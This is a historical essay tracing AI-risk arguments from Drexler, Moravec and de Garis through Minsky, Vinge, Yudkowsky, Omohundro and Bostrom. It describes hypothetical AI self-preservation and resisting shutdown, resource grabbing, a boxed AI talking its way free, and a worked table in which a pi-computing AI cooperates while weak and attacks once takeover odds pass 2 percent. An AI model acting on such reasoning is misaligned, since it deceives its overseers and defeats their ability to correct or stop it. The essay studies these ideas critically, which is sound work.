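Drexler knew that careful design would not protect anyone from other people's careless or hostile designs. In chapter 12 he considered the ways to stop the work and rejected each. Researchers who gave it up would leave it to others, and a ban in the democracies would give the lead to a more repressive state. A worldwide ban would have to separate AI from ordinary computing, but one leads to the other in small, profitable steps. Inspectors also could not find a program in a basement the way they can find a reactor. He did not trust a balance of power either, since with swift replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

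So Drexler wanted the democracies to stay ahead and use their lead to make everyone safe. Whoever built assemblers first, which he called the leading force, would begin by giving the world limited assemblers, which make only what their programs allow, so that other countries had less reason to develop their own. It might also destroy the records of how it made the first ones. These steps would give it time to build active shields, automated defenses that protect people without threatening anyone.

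Drexler's example was a defense against nuclear missiles. Satellites would fire only at a massive flight of missiles, whichever side had launched it, so nobody could use them to attack or to blockade space. No general would have day-to-day command of them. Other countries could inspect the design beforehand to verify what the system would and would not do.

An active shield would therefore be a powerful machine that people had deliberately put beyond their own control. This would be a great strength if they had given it the right purpose, but if they had not, they would be unable to interfere, as Wiener had warned. The Mailman in *True Names* was a shield of roughly this kind. A missile defense has a narrow job, but a shield against every dangerous replicator and AI would have to judge things its designers had never seen, so it would need much more freedom to decide for itself.

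The plan also depends on rival governments not acting while the leading force gains what Drexler called a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. He wanted to reassure them with open institutions and perhaps a role for the Soviet Union. In a later paper on assemblers and war, held in the Foresight Institute's archives, Mark Gubrud thought that unilateral "peace through strength" put the world on course for another world war. He preferred an integrated international security system, though he admitted that the agreements leading to it would need unprecedented restraint and might collapse.

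Somebody would also have to judge whether a shield or an AI was safe to use. Chapter 13 lists "Can we trust this AI system?" among the technical disputes to come. Drexler proposed to settle the facts in public hearings, an idea he took from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz. Each side would state its main facts and cross-examine the other. A technical panel accepted by both sides would then write up what was known and what was not, without giving advice on policy. This is a sensible way to deal with hidden or disputed evidence, but an honest panel in 1986 would have had to report that nobody knew how to measure an advanced AI's goals.

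### Could AI systems control AI systems?

Drexler ended chapter 11 by saying that AI systems can probably control other AI systems. His evidence was that systems often control others like them. Courts restrain other institutions, for example, and white blood cells kill bacteria. Because the two sides are similar, the attacker has no built-in advantage, and the defender has prepared positions and plenty of allies. He compared this to a constitution, in which the branches of government check one another.

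In general, it is reasonable to use one machine to supervise another that is too fast and too clever for people to supervise. The supervising machine can sometimes be less clever than the one it checks, because faults are often easier to spot than to avoid. Drexler admitted that defenses have often failed. Species have survived plagues partly because individuals differ, so some lived through each failure. But defenses that usually work are not much comfort if one failure could kill everyone, as Drexler feared with replicators.

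The comparison with a constitution also depends on rivalry. Legislators watch a president because they lose power if the president gains too much. AI systems would check one another only if they had different goals and could not gain more by cooperating. Legislators and presidents also have to live among the people they govern, and voters can remove them. Drexler's AI systems would need a comparable reason to care what people thought.

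Even if AI systems kept one another in check, people might not be safe, because the systems could do that without protecting humans. At least some of them would have to aim to protect people, and Drexler did not explain how to build one that did.

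## 1988 to 1993: Moravec, de Garis and the nanotechnology circle take up the question

Drexler hoped that AI systems could protect people from other AI systems. The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, argued that people would lose their place to machines anyway, and that this was nothing to mourn. His book *Mind Children* (1988) described a future in which a "tide of cultural change" has carried humanity off and its artificial progeny have taken over. Moravec already knew Drexler's warning, having reviewed *Engines of Creation* in *Technology Review* in October 1986.

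### Machines as heirs

Moravec argued that people inherit through both DNA and culture. Culture passes from mind to mind by example, language, books and lately computers, and it changes much faster than DNA. So far it has needed living people to carry it, but machines carry more of it every year, and eventually they will hold enough knowledge to repair, build and improve themselves without help. Culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job".

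He called this a genetic takeover. *Memetic Takeover*, a web essay on the idea, traces the name to a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith, a chemist who thought that clay crystals were the first things on Earth to inherit traits and evolve, and that organic molecules later displaced them. The comparison shows how one carrier of information can replace another, but it doesn't help people decide whether to welcome the change, because clay crystals had no interests that could be harmed.

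Samuel Butler had thought people would be safe as long as machines needed them to build more machines, and Moravec estimated when that would end. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, began with the retina. About a million nerve fibers leave it, each carrying about ten results a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce one result. That makes a billion instructions a second, about the speed of a Cray 2 supercomputer. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise. This gave ten trillion instructions a second, about a million times what a desk computer could do. The computing power a dollar could buy was growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so the gap would close in forty years.

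At that rate, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by less than seven years. The method therefore tolerates large errors about hardware, but it doesn't estimate when anybody will know how to program the machine. In 1978, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec expected truly smart machines by 2010. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, put robots that reason like people in the 2030s, at least twenty years later than his earlier forecast.

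Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that even benevolent machines would threaten people's existence, because they would compete with people for the same niche, cost less to make and maintain, and work without tiring. A company that employed people would lose business to one that did not. He thought that by about 2050 machines could run the companies and do the research, and society could operate "increasingly well without us".

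Moravec's 1991 paper has a gentler ending than his book. Industry moves into space, where there are more resources, and leaves the Earth as a nature preserve that the machines subsidize. Moravec did not explain why they would keep subsidizing it, so the survival of the people living there would still depend on the machines' goals.

He also expected robots to "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own" as people left more decisions to them. His description of how robots learn suggests how those purposes could arise. If a kitchen robot keeps banging its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef, a "pain" program detects each collision and makes the robot less likely to repeat what it just did. A "pleasure" program does the reverse when a task goes well. After enough collisions, the robot uses its other hand. It ends up pursuing whatever its makers' signals reward, even if they chose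 those signals badly.

Moravec suggested using the same mechanism to make robots kind. A robot clever enough to model other minds could send itself a trouble signal whenever its model of somebody showed distress. This is one of the period's few concrete proposals for making machines care about people. But the robot would learn to avoid the signal, which it could do by staying away from unhappy people as well as by helping them. Moravec himself saw a related flaw, that success signals could become an incapacitating addiction if they grew too strong. This is a little like the rule in EURISKO that learned to take credit for other rules' discoveries.

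### The case for going ahead

Moravec argued in *Mind Children* that we should build the machines even if they would displace us, because otherwise something else would eventually wipe us out, such as a deadly virus, an asteroid or the aging Sun. He thought a larger and more capable culture could foresee and survive more of these dangers, and that one that grew fast enough had some chance of lasting forever.

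The arithmetic supports the last part, extravagant as it sounds. A culture with a 10 percent chance of dying in every century will probably be gone within 700 years and has no chance of lasting forever. If growth halves the danger each century, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the culture has about an 81 percent chance of never dying.

But this calculation is about the survival of the culture, which Moravec had just explained would no longer need people. For people, the machines are an additional danger. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. If building the machines carried a one in a hundred chance of displacing everyone, people would need ten thousand centuries of perfect protection from such asteroids to offset that risk. Wars and engineered diseases are much likelier than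 asteroids, which strengthens Moravec's case, but people might be able to defend themselves against those with less capable machines.

Moravec therefore granted that machines will surpass us, develop purposes of their own, and outcompete us until we have no role, but he denied that this would be a loss. This is a real argument about values, because people already accept that they will die and that their descendants will live in ways they would find strange. Still, children do not usually eliminate their parents through economic competition, and parents who welcome an heir have not agreed to be eliminated that way.

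Whether machine successors would be worth having also depends on what they are like. I. J. Good had assigned zero value to a world of machines that could not be conscious. A machine that cared only about chess would be as much our artificial progeny as one that loved music, but few people would think of it as carrying on their culture. Anyone who relies on the successors being worth having therefore needs control over the machines' final goals, and the original worry is that people would lack that control.

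### Joining the machines

Moravec thought long life would lose much of its point if he had to spend it as a protected bystander, listening to ultraintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He proposed moving human minds into machines instead.

Moravec imagined a procedure in which a robot surgeon scans the top few millimeters of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that behaves like the scanned tissue, and adjusts the program until its signals match the tissue's. The patient then gets a button that switches between tissue and program. When the patient is satisfied that there is no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, and the mind is running on a computer that the surgeon connects to a new body.

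The button could not reveal a loss, because the surgeon has tuned the program to send the same signals as the tissue. The patient would report no difference even if something were missing. Running a thousand times faster, the new mind would soon find ordinary life tedious, so its owner would edit out boredom and then enlarge its memory. Minds would trade skills and memories until each contained mostly other people's. On this plan, the people who kept up best with machines would lose the most of their original selves. Moravec accepted that "life", "death" and "identity" would lose their present meaning. He had already written in 1978 that people might keep up with machines in space, "but only by profoundly changing ourselves".

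Readers disagreed about how alarming Moravec's forecast was. Joseph Weizenbaum called the book dangerous, according to a profile by Charles Platt. In the same profile, Moravec complains that the human form "clearly isn't designed to be a scientist". In 1991 the Austrian festival Ars Electronica described his forecast as a "horror scenario". Brad Leithauser's review of the book, *No Loyalty to DNA*, treated what Moravec predicted more calmly, as a new branch on the tree of life.

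John McCarthy refereed the manuscript for Harvard University Press. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, McCarthy (1986) recommended publication and asked for better references, less computer history and a second "n" at the end of von Neumann. He thought Moravec should admit that the ideas for tiny computers involved "wishful thinking". He did not mention the replacement of humanity, but referees write mainly about what an author should fix, so this omission is weak evidence of his views. Ten years earlier he had doubted that machines would have motives like ours, and he may have found the prospect of replacement unconvincing.

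### De Garis and the dominant species

The Australian computer scientist Hugo de Garis expected similar machines and was frightened of them. In an essay written in May 1989 and published in a philosophy journal in 1990, he predicted that the main political question of the next century would be whether humans or machines should be the dominant species. He called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He compared his colleagues to the physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about nuclear war when they learned that the uranium atom could be split. He added that bombs at least have the advantage of being completely unintelligent.

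De Garis described a specific way a machine's goals could go wrong. He expected an artilect to improve itself by experimenting with its own structure and keeping the changes that worked. But every mind judges everything else by its top-level standards and has no higher standard by which to judge those. If the artilect experiments with its top-level standards too, the only test left may be the one living things face, whether the altered version survives.

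A machine that made random changes to itself could lose any sympathy it had for people. De Garis imagined such machines noticing a shortage of materials and deciding to remove the inferior species that consumed the most. He pointed out that humans kill mosquitoes and cattle with few qualms, and that human morality is only a product of evolution. He thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, would not help with a machine that changed itself at random.

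This is the most direct statement of the worry from these years, and it includes all four claims. But one of its main steps is partly a matter of definition. De Garis agreed that people would build intelligent machines that remained obedient, but said that these were not artilects by his definition. That leaves open whether anybody would have to build artilects.

It is also odd that such an intelligent machine would be so reckless. An artilect that cared about people and could foresee the result would have a reason to avoid experiments that might make it stop caring. De Garis's story works only if the artilect is careless, or if several artilects compete and the most reckless ones improve fastest and win.

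De Garis expected rivalry between governments. Military powers would say they could not stop in case the other side built smarter robot soldiers. He thought only a world state could enforce a ban, and that a full one would not form within the twenty to fifty years available, so he argued for at least a skeleton world government. Even then, he was unsure whether a ban should be permanent, because preventing the next stage of evolution might be a crime on a cosmic scale. He foresaw a bitter and perhaps military conflict between "Cosmists", who would set the artilects free to evolve, and "Terras", who would not. Moravec was already a Cosmist by this definition. One possible solution was to send the Cosmists to a distant planet and let them suffer the consequences, but the artilects might come back.

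Both men assumed that machines would speed up their own improvement. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, had looked at this more closely in a 1985 paper on the time scale of AI and its social effects. He estimated that within about ten years of the first machine with human-level ability, people could have ten thousand copies of it, which together would match the computer science community. If the machines then did the research that produced faster machines, growth would accelerate, and the formula for it would reach infinity at a definite date, which he called the infinity point.

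No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must stop holding before it reaches infinity. But Solomonoff's warning does not depend on infinite growth. He asked readers to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, airplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. He warned that people could not absorb so much change, which could happen even if the machines did exactly what people asked.

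### Accident and abuse

The people who had taken up Drexler's ideas on nanotechnology wrote mostly about dangers other than thinking machines, although they might seem the likeliest to continue his chapter on that subject.

In 1988, Brian Wowk wrote a long article on nanotechnology for Cryonics, the newsletter of a group that freezes its members after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Only about one page in fourteen concerns danger. Wowk feared surveillance, mind control, microbes designed for selective genocide, and omnivorous bacteria that could devastate the Earth's surface in weeks. He mentions AI in a parenthesis, as a tool for designing products. He hoped that artificial immune systems would protect both people and the biosphere, and he thought that opposing nanotechnology meant opposing civilization itself.

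The Foresight Institute's newsletter gave machine minds more coverage, but mainly covered how soon people could build them. In *Foresight Update No 4* (1988), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle described Thomas Landauer's analysis of memory experiments. Whether people studied text, pictures, music or nonsense syllables, they retained about two bits of information a second, which comes to a few hundred megabytes over a lifetime. Merkle didn't ask what goals a machine with human abilities might have, but he concluded that it might need little more hardware than already existed, if only somebody knew how to organize it. His conclusion was even bolder than Moravec's, although Moravec was considering the brain's speed rather than its storage.

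In the same issue, Russell Mills wrote that "we do not want self-reliant assemblers" and that people would build ones that needed outside information, energy or help to work. This rule is sensible for a replicator, which cannot go looking for what it lacks, but a genuine AI could ask or pay for what it needed.

The physicist John Cramer came closer to the worry in *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990), in a survey of nanotechnology in science fiction. He retold Theodore Sturgeon's story "Microcosmic God" (1941), about a biochemist who breeds a race of tiny, super-intelligent creatures and forces them to invent things for him by threatening them with death. They eventually invent a shield he can't penetrate and carry on behind it in private, while humanity waits nervously for them to come out. The story illustrates well Edward Fredkin's point that clever slaves are hard to keep. Cramer took from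 it only a warning that nanomachines are hard to control if people evolve them instead of designing them. He thought engineers could readily prevent runaway evolution, for example with counters that limit copying, and that the real danger was "misuse through human malice and stupidity".

Speakers at the circle's meetings had similar concerns. At an MIT symposium in January 1990, Gary Marx warned of a "Big Brother" society in which a privileged elite spies on everyone, and the chairman, K. E. Nelson, warned that foolishness or malice could turn replicating devices into a disaster. Foresight's first conference, in 1989, had talks on nanotechnology's consequences for medicine, the environment and the economy, and one on risk assessment. No title in the program mentions AI, although the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, head of Stanford's computer science department, gave the welcome. According to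 the institute's later article *Nanotech and AI*, people at its meetings had discussed since that first conference whether nanotechnology or AI would arrive first. People can debate that question at length without considering a machine's goals.

Drexler had moved in the same direction. In an afterword for the 1990 edition of *Engines of Creation*, he called abuse, rather than accident, the enormous problem. For gray goo this was a reasonable correction, since designers can guard against accidents by making replicators that need special supplies, but they can't stop a government from being malicious.

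But the danger from genuine AI that Drexler described in chapter 11 has no obvious place under either heading. In an accident, as the circle used the word, a machine with no aims gets loose, while in abuse, people use a machine for their own bad aims. If a machine pursues an aim of its own that nobody wanted, the harm is not abuse, because no person intends it. It also differs from an ordinary accident because the machine will work around attempts to stop it.

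In its publications from these years, the nanotechnology circle rarely stated directly that a genuine AI's goals might leave out human survival. When it discussed danger, it wrote almost entirely about gray goo, weapons and surveillance. Newsletters are a limited guide to what people believed because they do not record conversations, and the best argument on the subject seems to have come up in a conversation.

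### Was any of it possible?

Outside the circle, people mainly argued about whether assemblers could exist. In 1990 the Californian magazine Whole Earth Review printed a debate between Drexler and the journalist Simson Garfinkel. Garfinkel opened under the heading "Chemistry says it can't happen". He pointed out that people could not agree on what nanotechnology was. Howard Craighead of Cornell took it to mean making ever smaller devices with the techniques of the microchip industry, while Rick Danheiser of MIT thought it described what synthetic chemists already did.

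Chemists objected mainly to how much Drexler's machines looked like ordinary ones. *Foresight Update No. 8* reported that some of those at the MIT symposium were uncomfortable with gears and bearings made of molecules. Molecules bend, vibrate and drift in solution, and chemists get them to react by mixing huge numbers and letting them collide. Drexler replied that chemists thought this way because they had "never been able to build large, rigid, precise structures". In his designs, large, stiff parts would wobble less, and an assembler would put each molecule where it was needed.

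Some evidence from biology supported him. At the same meeting, Howard Berg of Harvard described the motor that drives a bacterium's tail, which is 25 nanometers across, has about 30 different parts, and can run forward or in reverse at up to 3,000 turns a minute. So molecular machines with moving parts are possible. But the bacterial motor is not evidence that people can build a general-purpose one out of diamond-like materials, which is much harder to show.

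The dispute affected the worry about AI indirectly, because Drexler had presented the two dangers together and a reader who decided that assemblers were impossible might dismiss both. But the central arguments of Moravec and de Garis didn't need assemblers. They relied on computers getting faster, which no chemist disputed. Whole Earth Review had itself published Moravec's *The Coming Divorce in Human Nature* in January 1989, more than a year before the argument about chemistry.

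### Minsky's chess player

Around 1990, Marvin Minsky remarked to Drexler that a machine might turn the universe's resources into computers in order to play perfect chess. The example shows that a machine with a modest final goal can still adopt a subgoal with vast consequences.

A chess program good enough to beat everybody can run on a cheap computer. To play perfectly, though, a machine needs the correct result (win, loss or draw) for each position it might reach, and chess has something like 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions. If each result could be stored on a single atom, the list would weigh about as much as a large asteroid. No known memory can store results that compactly, so a real list would weigh far more.

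Minsky called this only a potential subgoal. A machine would adopt it only if it knew there was a world beyond the board, could act in that world, and expected the extra computing to be worth the trouble. The chess programs of 1990 met none of these conditions, and neither do the better ones that followed. A genuine AI with the same final goal might meet all of them.

There is a similar story about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In the 2003 edition of their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote that Minsky once suggested that a program designed to settle the hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. They gave no date or publication. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described a "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe" in 2001. Nobody seems to have found a text in which Minsky himself gives the example.

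The two stories may be versions of one remark. Either way, Russell and Norvig credited Minsky with this kind of argument in their textbook twelve years before Drexler published his recollection. This makes it more likely that Drexler remembered the substance correctly, but it does not confirm the date.

The mathematical version is harsher in one respect, because nobody can know in advance how much computing a proof will need, so a machine looking for one always has a reason to get more. A machine listing chess positions would eventually finish and have no more use for matter. The proof task also sounds even more innocent, since it ends once somebody has a correct proof.

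Neither version of Minsky's argument depends on Moravec's competition or de Garis's random experiments, because in both the machine competently pursues the goal that people gave it. Later writers generalized the argument into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Minsky was on the Foresight Institute's board of advisers in 1988, so the nanotechnology circle had easy access to the argument, but he seems to have made it only in conversation.

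### Vinge's prisoner

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge returned to the singularity in a paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also considered Drexler's hope that people could confine such machines and use their results safely, but he thought physical confinement would not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, able to exchange only limited data with masters outside who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have years to think of helpful advice that would also happen to set him free. If the masters deliberated for an hour, he would have more than a century to prepare. The argument assumes that the masters will act on advice they don't fully understand. They could instead accept only answers they can check, such as mathematical proofs,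 or ignore the prisoner altogether. But the more advice they refuse, the less reason they have to keep the machine, and a less scrupulous rival might be following the advice of another one.

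## 1996 to 2014: the argument is rebuilt around goals

Vinge and Drexler both had keen readers on the Extropians mailing list, an internet forum for people who hoped that technology would free them from aging, scarcity and the limits of the human brain. In the late 1990s many on the list feared nanotechnology, and a few hoped that AI would save them from it, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American teenager. He later became the best-known advocate of the view that a superintelligence with almost any goal would be fatal to humanity.

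### AI as the rescuer

Like Drexler's circle, the Extropians worried mainly about what people would do with replicators. Anders Sandberg (1997), a Swedish member, pointed out that weapons keep getting stronger and cheaper while the share of madmen never falls to zero, so disasters become more likely. He thought bans, surveillance and artificial immune systems would all leave gaps. The only stable protection he could see was spreading people so widely that no single disaster would reach everyone.

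Yudkowsky (1996) called technologies for enhancing intelligence "far more powerful" than nanotechnology. Two years later he explained that he was hurrying to reach superintelligence "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". Another member, Billy Brown, doubted that there was such a race. He argued that even a fairly specialized assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead. He also distrusted any single being with unlimited power, and preferred a large community of near equals who could restrain one another.

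Yudkowsky (1999) dismissed Drexler's active shields as a "pipe dream". He thought they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but replicators designed as weapons would always beat them. He expected deterrence to fail because a country could develop such weapons less visibly than nuclear ones and would gain more by striking first. By November he had stopped worrying about gray goo, because he thought any half-sane designer could avoid it. After reading about the two world wars, he feared "nanowar" instead.

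A tongue-in-cheek post on the EA Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes his 1999 estimate that humanity had at most a 30 percent chance of survival. His most realistic dates were before 2015 for nanowar and 2020 for an AI that could improve itself beyond human level, so by his own estimates the AI would probably come too late to prevent the war. He wrote that he was therefore "not being picky" about what kind of superintelligence he would accept. Neither the nanowar nor the assemblers it required came about.

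### A subgoal of most goals

In August 1999 Yudkowsky argued with a member who signed himself den Otter. Den Otter (1999) wanted people to enhance their own minds before anyone built an AI that might kill them, and said that survival is the basic prerequisite for everything else. Yudkowsky answered that survival is only "an interim subgoal of most goals". As an exception, he gave someone who wanted to maximize human pleasure and might sensibly die in a raid on its enemies.

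This is close to the instrumental convergence thesis, nine years before anyone published it in full. But Yudkowsky used the idea to criticize selfishness in people, and in this exchange he did not ask what a machine would do to survive.

He also wrote that he would not mind if AIs exterminated him because he was no longer needed for their goals or his own. He wanted whatever was truly good, if anything was, and thought a superintelligence was the best way to serve it. Seven months earlier, he had described AI as humanity's primary hope of survival, which fits badly with this view. Perhaps he valued human survival mainly because people had to survive long enough to build a superintelligence.

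Yudkowsky thought that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, but that an AI could have a conscience. Den Otter replied that superintelligence would be a far worse weapon. He argued that people could trick or avoid replicators, which are stupid, while a superintelligence would keep finding new ways through every defense. Yudkowsky later agreed.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

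In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build a superintelligence. He soon began working on what he called Friendly AI, which would be benevolent toward people and stay so as it improved itself. The novelist Damien Broderick suggested that AI researchers would find this premature, like fitting a horse-drawn buggy with a windshield for supersonic speeds. Yudkowsky (2000) said this reminded him of the claim that replicators escaping into nature would be like cars learning to live off tree sap, and replied that he would start worrying when cars learned to reproduce.

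Yudkowsky (2001) still called AI "much less risky than nanotechnology" and thought he knew how to make it Friendly. He gave a formula for humanity's chance of survival, which multiplies three probabilities:

1. AI comes before nanotechnology.
2. Friendly AI is possible.
3. The first group to build AI succeeds in making it Friendly.

The formula assumes that everyone dies if nanotechnology comes first. Even under that assumption, which seems to favor haste, hurrying could be a mistake because it can lower the third probability, the chance of getting the design right. Suppose Friendly AI is certainly possible, and a careful project has a 40 percent chance of winning the race and a 50 percent chance of getting the design right. People then have a 20 percent chance of survival. If hurrying raises the chance of winning to 60 percent but cuts the chance of getting the design right to 25 percent,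 their chance of survival falls to 15 percent.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, from the same year, discussed how to design benevolent goals and how an AI's psychology would differ from a human's. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a later essay about his own mistakes, he recalled that by 2001 he had given up the belief that AI could not be dangerous but still planned to build it as fast as possible.

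Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates the complete change to late 2002, and *My Naturalistic Awakening* explains it. For a story, he invented a physical device that forced events toward a particular outcome without thinking. Human intelligence and natural selection also make some outcomes far more likely than they would otherwise be, and he began to see all three as examples of one kind of process. Such a process needs a way to link actions to outcomes and a standard for choosing among the outcomes. Changing the standard makes the process steer toward something else, and nothing in the process makes it check whether the standard is wise.

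He then reconsidered the goal system he had designed in 1997. He concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. In effect, it would have pursued the usual subgoals without any final goal.

Yudkowsky says he is unsure of the order of these events and even of the years. But his posts from the time make his account easier to check than Drexler's recollection of 1977. They show that he considered AI the lesser danger in January 2001, and he took the opposite view in a chapter he wrote by 2007. The date of late 2002 depends on his memory.

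### Gray goo loses its place

Most people who learned of these dangers in 2000 did so from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998 had alarmed him. In his Wired article "Why the future doesn't need us", Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threaten us with extinction because their products can copy themselves and small groups could misuse them. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, an approach Drexler had considered and rejected in 1986.

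Joy's essay quotes a long passage about machines by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with mail bombs. In it, people let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually society becomes too complicated for people to run, and turning off the machines "would amount to suicide". The passage resembles Marvin Minsky's 1984 warning about delegation, but it does not require a design error, because the machines end up in control whatever their goals are. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, expected humanity to muddle through "with only a few major catastrophes".

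In his 2002 paper "Existential Risks", Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He ranked the sudden disasters roughly by how likely he thought they were, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental gray goo sixth. In his example of badly programmed superintelligence, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

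Bostrom still wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky had in 1999. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that it could help them build defenses against replicators, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The Foresight Institute later made the case more warmly, comparing other powerful technologies to guns given to children lost among wolves and bears, and AI to an adult given to them instead, which assumes that the adult cares about the children.

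In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which argued that nobody needs to build machines capable of becoming gray goo. Factories made of molecular machinery could be highly productive without being able to move around, live on natural materials or evolve. Each could help make another factory without containing any small machine that copies itself. Phoenix and Drexler wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous replicator, but they thought weapons were the bigger problem, because weapons would be easier to build and more attractive to investors. Their argument rules out gray goo as a likely accident of ordinary manufacturing, but a determined person could still build a replicator for an attack.

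### Omohundro's drives

Removing self-replication does not make an AI safe in the same way, as the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro explained in a paper for a 2008 conference on general AI. Omohundro, who had posted the abstract beforehand (Omohundro 2007), argued that harmless goals do not guarantee a harmless AI. Without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

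*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a system that pursues goals will try to improve itself, because a better version would achieve more. To do that well, it needs a standard for what counts as better, which is easy to set with one goal but harder with several. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a machine that plays both chess and checkers and has to decide how much each game matters. Omohundro expected such a machine to express its goals as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.

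A machine without consistent preferences can waste its resources. Suppose it prefers chess to checkers, checkers to bridge and bridge to chess, and uses a little electricity whenever it switches. It could keep switching until its battery ran out and gain nothing. A machine that noticed this would have a reason to rank the three games.

The other drives follow from having a utility function:

- The machine will protect the function from changes, because a version with different goals would not pursue the present ones.
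- It will protect the way it measures success from corruption.
- It will protect itself from harm.
- It will acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because they will appear "unless explicitly counteracted", so his claim is about what happens if designers do nothing. He also discussed exceptional systems that would want to change their goals.

In a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko pointed out a weakness in this kind of argument. His example was a program that puts the world in state A, then state B, and repeats this forever. It can't be maximizing the value of the current state, since it would stay in whichever state it valued more. Another reader replied that it could be maximizing a function that rewards alternation. Roko answered that, by that standard, every agent trivially maximizes something. He was right, so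 we can't predict from a utility function alone whether a machine will protect itself or seek resources. Omohundro's conclusions also require the machine to have goals about the wider world that it can better achieve with more time and matter.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) set out the argument as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could be superb at all of these and have counting the grains of sand on one beach as its only final goal.

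This thesis contradicts the hope that a clever enough machine would discover what is right and do it, roughly what Yudkowsky had relied on in 1999. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire would support the thesis, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it. He argued that even if a fully rational being would have to care about morality, a machine could plan extremely well while lacking that part of rationality. He used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging to have all his painful operations on Tuesdays.

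The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. A very simple machine may not have room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. Even Caplan (2016), an economist skeptical of Yudkowsky's case, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but many people who accept this still doubt that engineers would build a dangerous AI.

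The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed five. Each has exceptions:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists can keep working on its goal. But if a copy would do the work as well, the original has less reason to preserve itself.
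- **Keeping its final goals.** An agent will usually avoid changes to them, though it might adopt a new goal of keeping promises so that others would trade with it.
- **Becoming more intelligent.** This usually helps, unless it costs too much or good advice is available. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself, and then digests part of its brain.
- **Better technology.** An agent will want it if the benefits outweigh the costs of developing and learning to use it.
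- **More resources.** Almost any project can use more matter and energy, but a latecomer may find that rivals have already taken everything.

Bostrom preferred not to call these goals "drives", because an agent can pursue them without feeling any urge to. Nearly everybody has reasons to file a tax return, for example, but nobody has a drive to do it.

### A worked example

Bostrom's own example of a harmless-sounding goal is calculating the digits of pi. Suppose an AI values each digit equally and cares about nothing else. It compares plans by their expected utility, which here is just the number of digits each plan would produce multiplied by its chance of success. It can stay in its own data center, buy spare electricity, or take over the power plants and farmland that people need. If people stop a takeover, they switch it off and it gets no digits. The numbers are invented:

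| Plan | Digits if it works | Chance that it works | Expected digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in its data center | 1 trillion | 100% | 1 trillion |
| Buy spare electricity | 20 trillion | 100% | 20 trillion |
| Take over, while still weak | 1,000 trillion | 1% | 10 trillion |
| Take over, once stronger | 1,000 trillion | 3% | 30 trillion |

The AI, whose goal is to compute digits, cooperates with people while it is weak and buys its electricity. Once its chance of a successful takeover passes 2 percent, it attacks, still pursuing the same goal. People do not appear in its calculation. Bostrom warned that a machine's behavior could turn "sinister" as soon as destroying humanity promised more digits than cooperating.

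The result assumes that the AI understands it can act outside its data center, that extra digits are worth as much to it as the first ones, and that a takeover offers far more than trade. If people could sell it enough power for 500 trillion digits, it would keep buying until its chance of a successful takeover passed 50 percent.

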